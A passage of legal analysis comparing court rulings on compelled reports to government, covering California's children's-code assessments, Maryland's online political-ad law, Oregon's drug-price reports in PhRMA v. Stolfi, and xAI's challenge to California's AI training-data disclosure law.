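The company reports to the government in both of the cases contrasted here, and only the kind of risk changes. The passage is good evidence that the subject of the assessments, not their audience, led to strict scrutiny. It is weaker support for the constitutionality of other reporting laws, because it was not necessary to the decision, is qualified by "might," and does not state the test that a report on some other risk would have to pass.

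California's privacy law calls for risk assessments as well as counts of requests. Businesses would submit those assessments to a state agency, and the institute was worried about assessments of that kind. By comparing only the counts, the judges also avoided the harder case of a report that requires judgment but has nothing to do with speech, such as an estimate of how likely a company is to lose its customers' data. They approved of requiring businesses to report numbers, condemned requiring them to give opinions about content, and made only the cautious remark about other risks to address reports that fall in between.

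Goldman expects the decision to reach further, because anyone who assesses the risks of a website that publishes content must give opinions about that content. The same objection could therefore apply to every mandate to assess such risks, including some proposed for AI. This argument is persuasive for publishers of content, but it does not extend to risks that can be described without judging what anyone has said, a distinction the court took care to make.

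### The second appeal

The 2024 ruling upheld the injunction against the assessments but lifted it for most of the Act, because the trial judge had not examined the full range of situations the other provisions would cover, as *Moody* requires. The challenge to the assessments easily met that standard because every covered business had to ask whether its product might expose children to harmful material, even if the answer was no.

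NetChoice then argued more broadly that the definition of a covered business, one whose service children are "likely" to use, itself singled out speech by its content and so made the entire Act constitutionally suspect. The trial judge agreed in March 2025 and blocked the Act again. California appealed, and the same three appeals judges decided the case, No. 25-2366, on March 12, 2026.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected the broader theory. A business can come under the Act because its records show that many of its users are children, which can be determined without looking at content. The state's examples included ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps. The court lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole and against a requirement to estimate users' ages. It left in place the injunction against several limits on the use of children's data and a ban on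 manipulative designs ("dark patterns") because those provisions were too vague.

They did not reconsider the assessments, which remained blocked and were "not at issue." But the Ninth Circuit did contrast the assessment duty, which had raised the same First Amendment problem for every business, with the definition, which did not.

Both sides could call the result a victory. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) emphasized NetChoice's losses, while NetChoice counted five of the six provisions it had challenged as still blocked and described the sixth as "hanging by a thread." The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the state had agreed to pause enforcement temporarily during an earlier round, so the Act might stay unenforced for some time. In its preliminary ruling on the assessments, the court found only that NetChoice would probably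 win on that point.

### Maryland's political-advertising law

Maryland passed its law in May 2018, after Russian nationals used social media to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. The state already required buyers of political advertising on television, on radio and in print to identify themselves and report their spending. The new law extended those rules to buyers of online ads, and nobody challenged that extension. It also imposed duties on websites that carried the ads and had at least 100,000 visitors a month, including newspaper sites as well as social networks. *The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and several smaller papers sued.

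The first duty required a website to publish the name of the buyer, the people who controlled the buyer and the price within 48 hours of a sale, and to keep the information up for a year after the election. The second required it to keep records that the State Board of Elections could inspect on request, including a copy of the ad, the candidate or ballot question it supported or opposed, when and roughly where it ran, its intended audience and how often people saw it. If a website failed in either duty, the attorney general could ask a court to order the ad's removal, and defying the order was a crime.

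The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled unanimously for the newspapers on both duties. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that the law singled out political speech and compelled newspapers to speak, and that it made no difference that they had to supply facts rather than opinions. The law also created costs and legal risks that would lead many websites to stop accepting political ads. A candidate has to advertise and will put up with some paperwork, but a newspaper can sell the same space to another advertiser. Google had already stopped taking state and local election ads in Maryland.

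The inspection duty raised "the same set of concerns and more." It made newspapers hand over information to regulators and brought the state into an "unhealthy entanglement" with the press. Wilkinson's main worry was that the inspections had no clear limit. Maryland was asking for an ad's target audience, but it might later ask for the names of the buyer's officers or donors. He cited *NAACP v. Alabama* for the danger that such a power would discourage speech. Like the Ninth Circuit, the Fourth Circuit relied on an association case to explain why a demand by officials can burden speech. The comparison is imperfect, because the NAACP's lists named its members and the Maryland records mostly described ads that the public had already seen.

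The worry about future demands is also speculative. The law listed six items and set a minimum period for keeping them, and a legislature that wanted more would have had to pass another law. In the same opinion, the court faulted Maryland for relying on speculation about where Russian ads might appear next. The concern about entanglement is sounder, because officials who were candidates, or owed their jobs to one, would have had a continuing right to ask a newspaper about its dealings with their opponents.

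The court held that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, so it did not choose between that standard and strict scrutiny. Maryland's aim was important, but the law did little to achieve it. By the state's own account, the Russian campaign had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. Nor did it cover most of the paid ads, which had stirred up anger about race or guns without mentioning a candidate or ballot question. Maryland could not identify a single foreign political ad that had run on a news site, yet the law applied to *The Cecil Whig*, a small local paper, as well as to Facebook.

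The judges assessed the law's fit as a whole, without considering whether the inspection duty might have survived on its own. Inspectors might have learned something useful about foreign interference by seeing whom an ad was aimed at, even if voters learned very little from the public postings. However, most of the defects applied equally to the posting and inspection duties, since inspectors would have found no foreign ads in the newspapers' records either.

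The Maryland Appellate Blog's *Breaking News the Sky Is Falling* (2020) criticized the decision, calling it ironic that the *Post* had led the attack on a transparency law and describing the newspapers' complaints about editorial control and record-keeping as "dubious." This criticism has some merit, because a newspaper's advertising department already knows when an ad ran and how many people saw it, and the buyer had to supply the information that the law required the paper to post or keep.

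*McManus* is only partly a case about confidential filings. The opinion does not mention any promise by the Board of Elections to keep the records secret, so the court never considered how much such a promise would matter. The ruling also covers only the newspapers that sued. The judges noted that broadcasters have long had to keep comparable records, because they use scarce public frequencies, and that Maryland could impose the same duties on ad buyers. The state could therefore have required someone other than a newspaper to give the same officials much of the same information.

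### A report that California would have published

In September 2024, nineteen days after ruling on children's assessments, the same three Ninth Circuit judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the content moderation case in which the trial court had applied *Zauderer*. California required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and three other categories, what they did about each, and how many posts they had flagged or removed. The attorney general had to publish the reports in what the California Attorney General's *AB 587* describes as a searchable online repository. California called this a transparency measure, and the judges responded, "transparency into what?" They said that a company's view on whether a post about election fraud is misinformation was a political opinion, and that it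 did not become commercial speech because the company had already written it into a policy. They applied strict scrutiny, and California did not claim that the reporting requirement could survive it.

The ruling blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the requirement to report definitions, because the law made companies sort the numbers by the same disputed categories. Counting posts removed as "extremism", unlike counting all removed posts, requires a judgment about what extremism is. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could require companies to file their terms of service, or to explain how they enforce them, without reference to those categories. It distinguished laws in Texas and Florida that required general moderation standards or overall statistics.

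### Subject and audience

The two California cases come closest to a controlled comparison of confidential and public reports. The same judges heard both on the same day, and both laws required companies to give their views on objectionable speech. Reports under the children's law would have stayed in the attorney general's files, while those under the other law would have gone online, and the judges applied strict scrutiny to both. The comparison is imperfect because the children's law also made companies act on what they wrote. That extra burden may have offset any advantage the state gained from confidentiality.

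A less noticed part of the 2024 *NetChoice* opinion removes some of that doubt. The Act also required businesses to explain their privacy terms and other policies to users in language that children could understand. The court agreed that this requirement always compelled speech, but it lifted the injunction against it because much of what companies would have to say was probably factual and uncontroversial. The opinion thus treated a duty to address the public more leniently than a duty to write confidential reports.

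| What the law demanded | Who would read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of harmful content, with plans to reduce it (*NetChoice*) | The attorney general, in confidence | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| Policies in language suited to children (*NetChoice*) | Users | Injunction lifted |
| Definitions of hate speech and similar categories (*X Corp.*) | The attorney general, then the public | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
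| Buyers and prices of political ads (*McManus*) | The public | Blocked for the newspapers under exacting scrutiny |
| Details of political ads (*McManus*) | The Board of Elections, on request | Blocked for the newspapers under exacting scrutiny |

In these cases the subject of a report mattered more than its audience. The Texas book ratings fit this pattern because they were also judgments about the content of other people's speech. Whether the government demanded facts or judgments explained most of the results in the tax and bank cases. But in *McManus*, nearly everything Maryland demanded was factual, and the newspapers still won. A demand for facts is evidently less likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when the facts are about political speech and a newspaper has to supply them.

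Officials have no power to order platforms to remove lawful political posts or to choose a newspaper's campaign ads, so reports on those subjects are more useful for pressuring platforms and newspapers than for enforcing the law, whether or not the public sees them.

The court in *X Corp.* still gave publicity some weight. It considered that companies would face a backlash from users and the public however they defined the categories, and it suggested that the state could inform consumers without making a company define the categories "in a public report." A confidential version of that law would have avoided the backlash, but on the court's reasoning it would still have compelled political opinions.

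Many reports mix questions about speech with questions about other things, and the two California decisions treated such reports differently. In *X Corp.*, the judges blocked only the parts of the report on the disputed categories and asked the trial court whether the rest could stand alone. In *NetChoice*, they blocked the entire assessment because most of its questions concerned content, although two of them might have been acceptable by themselves. If a legislature puts one question about harmful speech into a long report on other risks, courts may therefore block only that question, but they may block the whole report if most of its questions are about speech.

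## Drug-price reports that the state publishes: PhRMA v. Stolfi (2025)

A year after *X Corp.*, a different panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain their price increases to a state agency, which then publishes much of what they report. *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) discusses at length whether a report to government differs from a statement to the public, a question the earlier decisions had mostly dealt with in a few sentences. Two of the three judges thought the two differ and that strict scrutiny should be the exception for such reports. They did not make this the rule because Oregon would have won either way.

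### What Oregon asks

Oregon passed HB 4005, the Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act, in 2018. It requires manufacturers to report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, if the drug's national list price rose by 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. Similar rules cover some expensive new drugs, but the case was about existing ones.

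Most of the report consists of figures. The company gives the drug's current price, its launch price and each year's increase over the past five years. It also gives the past year's revenue and profit, the ten highest prices paid in other countries, any research costs covered by public funds, and its own costs for making, marketing, distributing and monitoring the drug. It must name any generic version and attach supporting documents. The company must also report "[t]he factors that contributed to the price increase," which requires more than a search of its records. The state's Department of Consumer and Business Services interpreted this in a regulation as a "narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the increase and its size. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000 a day.

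The department must post the reports on its website. If a company claims that an item is a trade secret, the department must withhold it unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, and the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, counted more than 10,500 by December 2023. The department had not published any of that information. When the trial judge asked whether the lawsuit had influenced this, Oregon's lawyer said that it was "possible." Parts of many reports therefore stayed confidential, but companies had no guarantee that this would continue.

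PhRMA sued in December 2019 and won in the trial court in 2024. The judge classified the reports as commercial speech but refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial topic. He held that the law failed intermediate scrutiny because Oregon had no evidence that the law would work. PhRMA had argued only against the duty to explain the factors behind an increase, but the judge struck down the whole reporting requirement, including the part covering list prices. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025.

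### Two ways to review a report

Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung, began by distinguishing government reporting requirements from direct disclosure requirements. HB 4005 is a government reporting requirement even though the reports appear online, because the department posts them and the company does not have to address the public.

Both kinds of law receive some First Amendment scrutiny. Courts have a fairly settled method for direct disclosure. They apply strict scrutiny if the law dictates a particular message, unless the message is commercial speech. Koh wrote that the right method for reports to government is "less clear."

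PhRMA wanted the court to use the same method for both. Koh called this the "presumptively strict" approach, because every compulsory report would face strict scrutiny unless its content was commercial. Under Oregon's proposal, which she called the "potentially strict" approach, a report would face strict scrutiny only if it had to include a political or ideological statement. The majority's examples show where the two approaches would lead to different results.

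| What the company or charity must report | Strict scrutiny by default (PhRMA) | Strict scrutiny only for political or ideological statements (Oregon) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug prices, costs and reasons for increases (HB 4005) | Not strict, because the speech is commercial | Not strict |
| Views on harmful content or hate speech (*NetChoice*, *X Corp.*) | Strict | Strict |
| A charity's mission, activities and finances (IRS Form 990) | Probably strict | Not strict |

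Koh found "several compelling reasons" to prefer Oregon's approach. The Eighth Circuit in *Sindel* and the D.C. Circuit in *Full Value* had refused to treat reports as compelled speech just because they were mandatory, and the concurrence in *Rowe* had reasoned similarly about disclosures to business customers.

Koh also thought that the usual definition of commercial speech fits reports badly. The three factors the court considered in *NetChoice* come from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a contraceptive maker's unsolicited mailings, and they suit things a company chooses to tell the public. A report to an agency is not an advertisement, and the company files it because the law requires it, not to make money. Adapting Judge Srinivasan's objection in the conflict-minerals case, Koh argued that if courts applied the factors rigidly, they would review a yearly reporting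 requirement more strictly than a requirement to put the same figures in television advertisements.

The majority's best example is Form 990, the long-established public form on which charities describe their mission and spending. A charity is not selling anything when it fills out the form, so PhRMA's approach would probably subject the form to strict scrutiny. Oregon's approach avoids that result without requiring a judge to treat a charity's accounts as commercial speech.

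However, Koh's majority opinion did not say which test Oregon's approach would apply to a report that is neither commercial nor political, a question she observed *X Corp.* had also left open. The decisions she relied on used different tests: rational-basis review in *Full Value* and intermediate scrutiny in a Tenth Circuit case on fundraisers.

### When the state publishes the facts

*Sindel* and *Full Value* only partly supported Oregon's position, because neither decision approved a law that made the reported information public. Koh turned to two Supreme Court cases about charities to address public disclosure.

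In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), an Illinois village allowed charities to ask for donations only if they spent at least 75 percent of the proceeds on charitable purposes. The Court struck down the rule and said the village could fight fraud by less intrusive means, such as promoting disclosure of charities' finances. Illinois already required charities to report on their fundraising and kept those reports open to the public. Eight years later, in *Riley*, the Court recommended that North Carolina publish fundraisers' forms and wrote that the state "may constitutionally require fundraisers to disclose certain financial information to the State."

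Koh concluded that government publication "should not necessarily change the analytical framework." She noted that HB 4005 leaves drug companies free to tell customers whatever they like about prices.

The two cases are good support for a state's power to collect and publish facts, but they do not settle how courts should review such a law, because nobody in either case challenged the reporting rules. *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000), the Tenth Circuit case, comes closer to answering that question. Utah made fundraising consultants explain the factual basis for their projections of how much a charity would receive, and document that any flat fee was reasonable. The state opened these reports to the public. The court upheld the requirements under intermediate scrutiny, even though charitable appeals receive full First Amendment protection. But it treated the law as a content-neutral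 rule about solicitation, not as compelled speech, so the case is an imperfect match for HB 4005.

The majority gave confidentiality little weight in either side's favor. It cited *NetChoice*, the case about children's risk assessments, as rejecting the argument that a reporting requirement cannot unconstitutionally compel speech if the reports are confidential. When PhRMA complained that HB 4005 exposed companies' "internal decisionmaking," Koh answered that PhRMA had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the First Amendment analysis.

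### Why the reports counted as commercial speech

Koh had doubts about the commercial-speech test but applied it because PhRMA read *X Corp.* as requiring it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, the *Bolger* factors are guides, and speech also counts as commercial if it "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction." The court had already applied the doctrine to a San Francisco rule that required landlords to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout.

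The majority reasoned that HB 4005's reports concern particular drugs on sale, and that manufacturers already disclose much of the information to the federal government or the public. It considered costs, profits and the reasons for a price increase "no less tethered" to sales than the price itself, and found that the information had "no independent expressive meaning" apart from those sales.

Part of this reasoning depends on publication. Koh explained that the First Amendment protects commercial speech largely because it informs buyers, and she classified the reports as commercial because they were closely tied to a sale and helped consumers. A confidential filing does not help consumers. It may help a state that buys drugs, as Oregon does, but an agency that buys nothing could not argue this. Keeping a report secret could therefore make the law harder to defend under PhRMA's approach,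 because the report would look less commercial. Oregon's approach would avoid this problem, because the state would not need to show that the speech was commercial.

The majority also distinguished *NetChoice* and *X Corp.*, which had applied strict scrutiny to reports that companies made to the government. Koh read both decisions as applying strict scrutiny because the laws demanded subjective opinions about political questions. People argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not a social network is involved, but they have little reason to discuss a drug's distribution costs apart from its sale. A manufacturer could state "as a matter of historical fact" what it had considered in setting a price, without saying whether the price was fair. It could also blame taxes or regulation for the increase. At oral argument, Oregon said the department would accept an answer as short as "supply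 cost increases, research costs, and investor return."

PhRMA said the law reinforced the state's message that manufacturers are to blame for high prices. Koh compared the report's categories to those on a nutrition label, which shoppers know the government chose. The public controversy over drug prices also did not make the speech noncommercial, since an advertisement remains commercial speech even when it touches on a political debate.

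Koh added that other financial rules already require companies to report their reasoning. For example, public companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission what their executive-pay programs are "designed to reward." The rule helps show that reports on internal decisions are common, but Koh did not cite a ruling that had upheld it against a First Amendment challenge.

### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

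Koh did not decide whether the reports qualified for *Zauderer* review, because she found that they passed the harder *Central Hudson* test.

The trial judge had faulted Oregon for offering no data showing that the law would reduce drug prices. Koh replied that Oregon had never claimed it would. The legislature wanted to give buyers more information and a stronger position in negotiations. The state was itself a large buyer, and the Oregon Health Authority spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs in 2022 for people in Medicaid and the children's health program. The majority thought it "common sense" that collecting and publishing information about prices and costs would help buyers negotiate.

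According to a footnote, the number of drugs whose price increases were large enough to require a report fell by 79 percent in the four years after Vermont passed a similar law in 2016. This is only a correlation, and some companies may have kept their increases just below the threshold.

The bargaining argument is stronger for the state than for private buyers because state officials receive the full reports. Private buyers see only what the department publishes, and the department had withheld everything that companies marked as a trade secret, which may include some of the information buyers most want.

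In challenging the law's scope, PhRMA argued only that it covered too little, because it left out other businesses in the supply chain. PhRMA did not propose a shorter report or identify an item that Oregon could do without. Koh answered that narrow tailoring guards against excessive regulation, not incomplete regulation, and that publication by the state was already the milder method recommended in *Riley*. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how much detail a state may demand, and the majority did not have to decide what would happen if a company proposed a workable shorter report.

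The majority also disagreed with the trial judge's decision to strike down every item. Koh wrote that if one part of the report had been unconstitutional, the judge should have removed only that part.

### Trade secrets as property

PhRMA also claimed that publishing a trade secret would take its members' property without compensation, violating the Fifth Amendment. All three judges rejected this facial challenge. They relied heavily on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could reasonably expect the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its data secret only if it had submitted the data between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised secrecy. HB 4005 makes no such promise, and the majority could not say that every possible disclosure would destroy a secret's value. *Monsanto* also suggests that a government may owe compensation if it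 breaks a statutory promise of confidentiality.

### Judge Bea's dissent

Judge Carlos Bea agreed about the property claim but thought much of the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment. He accepted the duty to report prices, revenue, time on the market and prices abroad, which he considered factual and uncontroversial. He objected to requiring disclosure of what he called pricing strategy, meaning the factors behind a price increase and related details about costs, profits and generic competitors. Bea considered this noncommercial speech, and Oregon had not claimed its law could survive strict scrutiny.

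He argued that sellers do not normally disclose their internal reasoning when they propose a sale, so a law that requires them to disclose it compels something other than commercial speech. Someone buying a Ford pickup, for example, does not expect the dealer to reveal management's estimates of competitors' prices or its forecasts of tariffs.

This also gave Bea an answer to the majority's point about television advertisements. In his view, the test concerns the content of speech, not its format or audience. A price increase is commercial speech whether it appears in an advertisement or a report to an agency, and a pricing strategy is noncommercial in either, so it is not odd to apply the ordinary tests to reports.

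Bea then argued that *X Corp.* controlled the case. The *X Corp.* panel had accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but not that reports revealing the company's "opinions about and reasons for" those terms were. Bea reasoned that a drug's price is also a term of sale, and HB 4005 requires manufacturers to report the reasons for it. He rejected the majority's distinction between opinions and historical facts because California had also asked for historical facts, and a platform whose policies did not define hate speech could answer "not applicable." Bea concluded that the majority's reasoning would have led to the opposite result in *X Corp.*, which a three-judge panel has no power to overrule.

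He also disputed that drug prices are less political than hate speech. In a September 2024 Gallup poll, 47 percent of respondents ranked cutting drug costs as the most important issue for their vote or among the most important. In July 2025 the White House announced letters telling manufacturers what they must do to lower prices. A company deciding on an increase may discuss how much public anger it would cause, whether that anger is justified and whether politicians would step in. Bea thought a duty to explain all major "nonfinancial factors" would expose those views. He added that the form's emphasis on costs implies that only higher costs can justify a higher price. He also said that inviting companies to blame someone else would draw them into the political argument.

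Oregon's assurance about a short list of factors did not satisfy him, because the state had said the list would be enough only if it explained the price increase. A company that raised its price because it expected tariffs on foreign competitors would have to say so.

Bea considered the discussion of Oregon's preferred approach wrong and unnecessary to the decision. *NetChoice* had applied the ordinary commercial-speech tests to a report that only officials would see, and had never described the required opinions as political or ideological. He read *Full Value* as holding only that someone who asks an agency for relief must give it the evidence, confidentially if necessary. *Sindel* concerned basic transaction details that the government needed to collect taxes and detect crime. In his view, the Supreme Court had endorsed only the publication of a price in *Schaumburg* and *Riley*, because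 the share of donations that a fundraiser keeps is in effect the price of its services.

Koh replied that there was "no difference in kind" between that percentage and the factors behind a drug's price. Bea's argument is stronger, because a percentage comes straight from the accounts, whereas explaining a decision requires someone to choose which reasons mattered. He is also right that drug prices are intensely political.

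Bea's comparison with *X Corp.* is less convincing. California made platforms report on contested categories such as extremism, which no one could define without taking a side. Oregon asks why a price went up, and a company can usually answer truthfully without saying who is to blame for expensive medicine. Bea's approach also leaves the problem of Form 990 unsolved, because his theory that a fundraiser's percentage is a price would not cover a charity's description of its mission.

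The dispute over the narrative may matter less in practice than either opinion suggests, because the department changed its regulation during the appeal to make the narrative voluntary. The statute still requires companies to report the factors, so Bea wrote that the change affected neither side's analysis.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit declined in October 2025 to rehear the case. In February 2026 PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it (*PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018).

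In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026), PhRMA's lawyers argue that the Ninth Circuit invented a category of commercial speech for reports that are "product-specific." The Supreme Court said in *Bolger* that a reference to a product does not by itself make speech commercial, and it warned in *NIFLA* against creating new categories of less-protected speech. In a footnote, the lawyers add that the justices could use the case to reconsider whether required commercial disclosures deserve weaker protection at all. Doing so would affect required disclosures far beyond drug prices.

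The lawyers' other main objection is to how the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Oregon's goal was to reduce "information asymmetries," meaning that sellers know things that buyers do not. They point out that every disclosure law reduces such asymmetries, so a court that accepts this goal as sufficient will never strike one down. They say that other appeals courts demand more. In 1996 the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law that made dairy producers disclose their use of a growth hormone, holding that consumers' wish to know was not enough. The D.C. Circuit said in its meat-label case that "idle curiosity" was not enough either, and in the conflict-minerals case it wanted evidence rather than an appeal to common sense.

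The petition treats publication as a crucial difference, which PhRMA had not done in the Ninth Circuit. According to Koh, it argued there that all reports to government are legally equivalent to direct disclosures. PhRMA now distinguishes *Sindel* because the taxpayer's information went to the IRS confidentially, and *Full Value* because the agency was the only audience. It argues that HB 4005, by contrast, serves its purpose only if the public sees the reports. This tactic is sensible, since the justices are unlikely to want to cast doubt on tax returns. It also means PhRMA could win in a way that strengthens the case for lenient review of confidential filings.

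The Ninth Circuit's opinion gives the justices some reasons to deny review. Koh called her commercial-speech analysis "fact-cabined," which is hard to reconcile with the petition's claim that any product-specific report now counts as commercial speech. Citing a Second Circuit decision, she accepted that consumers' curiosity is generally not a sufficient interest, and she relied instead on the state's interest in fair bargaining, so the conflict among the courts is narrower than PhRMA suggests. The Vermont law in that case also required direct disclosure, which *Riley* treats as more burdensome. In Oregon, the narrative is now voluntary, and the record showed no case in which the state had published a claimed trade secret.

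In March, Oregon waived its right to respond to PhRMA's petition for Supreme Court review, but the Court requested a response two weeks later, according to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) repeated in June that the Ninth Circuit's approach was novel and warranted review.

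On June 22 the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, whether they should hear the case, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) says the Court makes about a dozen such requests a term and eventually hears roughly 70 to 75 percent of the cases involved.

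Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, hopes that the Court will reverse. He asks how a company can be sure that it has listed every relevant factor in enough detail to avoid a penalty, and writes that HB 4005 does the same harm as corporate espionage. His question about penalties is fair, at least for the original regulation, but the comparison with espionage is hard to reconcile with the department's record of withholding every claimed trade secret. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, writes that the case raises broader questions about how far states can compel companies in regulated sectors to disclose trade secrets.

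The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case, and its request to the Solicitor General did not suspend the Ninth Circuit's decision. *Stolfi* therefore still binds federal trial courts in California, Oregon and the other states in the Ninth Circuit. Under the decision, if a state's law passes intermediate scrutiny, the state may require a company to report economic information about a particular product, including the company's reasons for a price increase, and may publish that information.

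The majority's preference for Oregon's approach has less authority. Bea said he was responding to it so that it would not become precedent, because in the Ninth Circuit even statements unnecessary to a decision can bind later judges if they are well reasoned. The preference seems unlikely to bind them, since the majority expressly declined to resolve whether *X Corp.* requires PhRMA's approach. A trial judge in California reviewing a report that is neither commercial nor political could follow Koh's reasoning and avoid strict scrutiny, or read *X Corp.* as PhRMA does and apply strict scrutiny.

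## Training-data summaries posted for the public: xAI v. Bonta

On March 4, 2026, a federal trial judge in California relied on *Stolfi* in refusing to block AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data on their own websites. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had sued. Because AB 2013 requires direct disclosure, xAI could object to what its rivals would do with the information as well as to having to speak at all.

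### What developers have to post

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers had to post the first training-data summaries by January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. A developer must post a new summary when it substantially changes a system.

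The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Most are plain facts, such as the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them. These two topics come closest to Oregon's demand that drug companies explain their prices.

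AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026) expected the attorney general to enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law (*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI). As of January, the attorney general had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted fairly general summaries. OpenAI's sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, partner data and synthetic data.

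xAI posted a similarly broad summary "[a]s a precaution" and said that it revealed no trade secrets. Its fear was that California would find the summary too thin and demand more. The lawsuit is therefore largely about how much detail the state may require, which nobody yet knows.

### xAI's First Amendment claims

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. The company challenged AB 2013 under the First Amendment only as it applied to xAI. That spared it from having to address every developer the law covers, as *Moody* would have required, but it made evidence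 about xAI's own data more important.

xAI argued first that courts must apply strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates what a developer says. It relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, and stressed that the right to stay silent extends to facts.

xAI also accused California of viewpoint discrimination. AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defense, and xAI took these exemptions as a sign that the state favors some ideas over others. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, and the exemptions do not seem to depend on any opinion a system might express. xAI had stronger evidence in a Senate analysis of the bill, which described the summaries as a way to help "identify and mitigate biases." xAI argued from this that California was trying to change AI models' output by pressuring developers over the data they use.

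Finally, xAI argued that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because it does little for consumers. People judge a model by how well it works, xAI said, and it already publishes "model cards" with test results. In its view, few users could tell from a dataset's source or size whether one model is better than another, but competitors could, and the summaries would give them a "roadmap" for copying Grok. xAI added that the law also covers old models that hardly anyone still uses.

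The point about old models is a fair criticism of the law's scope, but the claim that consumers have no use for the information is much less convincing. A novelist may want to know whether a model was trained on copyrighted books, and a hospital may want to know whether it was trained on patients' records, neither of which a performance test would show.

### The order of March 4

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied the injunction. Sources conflict on the court and the date. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that xAI sued in the Northern District, but the caption of xAI's motion names the Central District. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) refers to a "Thursday order," which would mean March 5. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Supreme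 Court in the Oregon drug-price case, dates the order to March 4, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported the ruling that day.

According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judge read Ninth Circuit precedent to require strict scrutiny of direct public disclosures unless the speech is commercial. *Stolfi* had left unsettled which level of scrutiny applies by default to reports to government, but AB 2013 did not raise that question.

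The judge then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit includes in that category statements that inform people about "actual or potential" transactions, even if, like the summaries, they do not propose a sale. AB 2013 helps the public decide whether to use a model, or rely on its output, instead of a competitor's. The judge saw "nothing political" in wanting to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical or scientific data. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically biased, which they are entitled to do.

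The judge also rejected the claim that California was trying to influence what models say. xAI had quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," but those words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in AB 2013 lets the state censor a model because of its training data. The other passage xAI cited, about identifying and mitigating biases, does little to change this, because a state can help buyers look for bias without telling developers which opinions their models should express.

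This reasoning goes somewhat further than *Stolfi*, which concerned the prices of drugs on sale. AB 2013 covers free systems, and the judge referred to people who use a model or rely on its answers, not only to paying customers. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI objects that any fact about a product could influence a customer, so the commercial category would have no limit. Its example is a carmaker that privately thinks a rival's SUV is better than its own. The example tests the theory well, but it involves an opinion about a competitor, whereas AB 2013 mostly requires disclosure of what went into a product.

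After classifying the speech as commercial, the judge had to choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But he applied *Central Hudson*'s intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was "even further afield" from that setting. He wrote that xAI had asked for *Zauderer*, which may have been a mistake, since xAI's motion argued for strict scrutiny and did not cite that case.

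The order is least secure where it rules out *Zauderer* for lack of a misleading advertisement. In the Berkeley case about cell-phone radiation, the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a safety warning that did not correct any misleading advertisement, so the lack of one should not have kept it from applying to AB 2013. The judge's caution about applying *Zauderer* made the law harder for California to defend.

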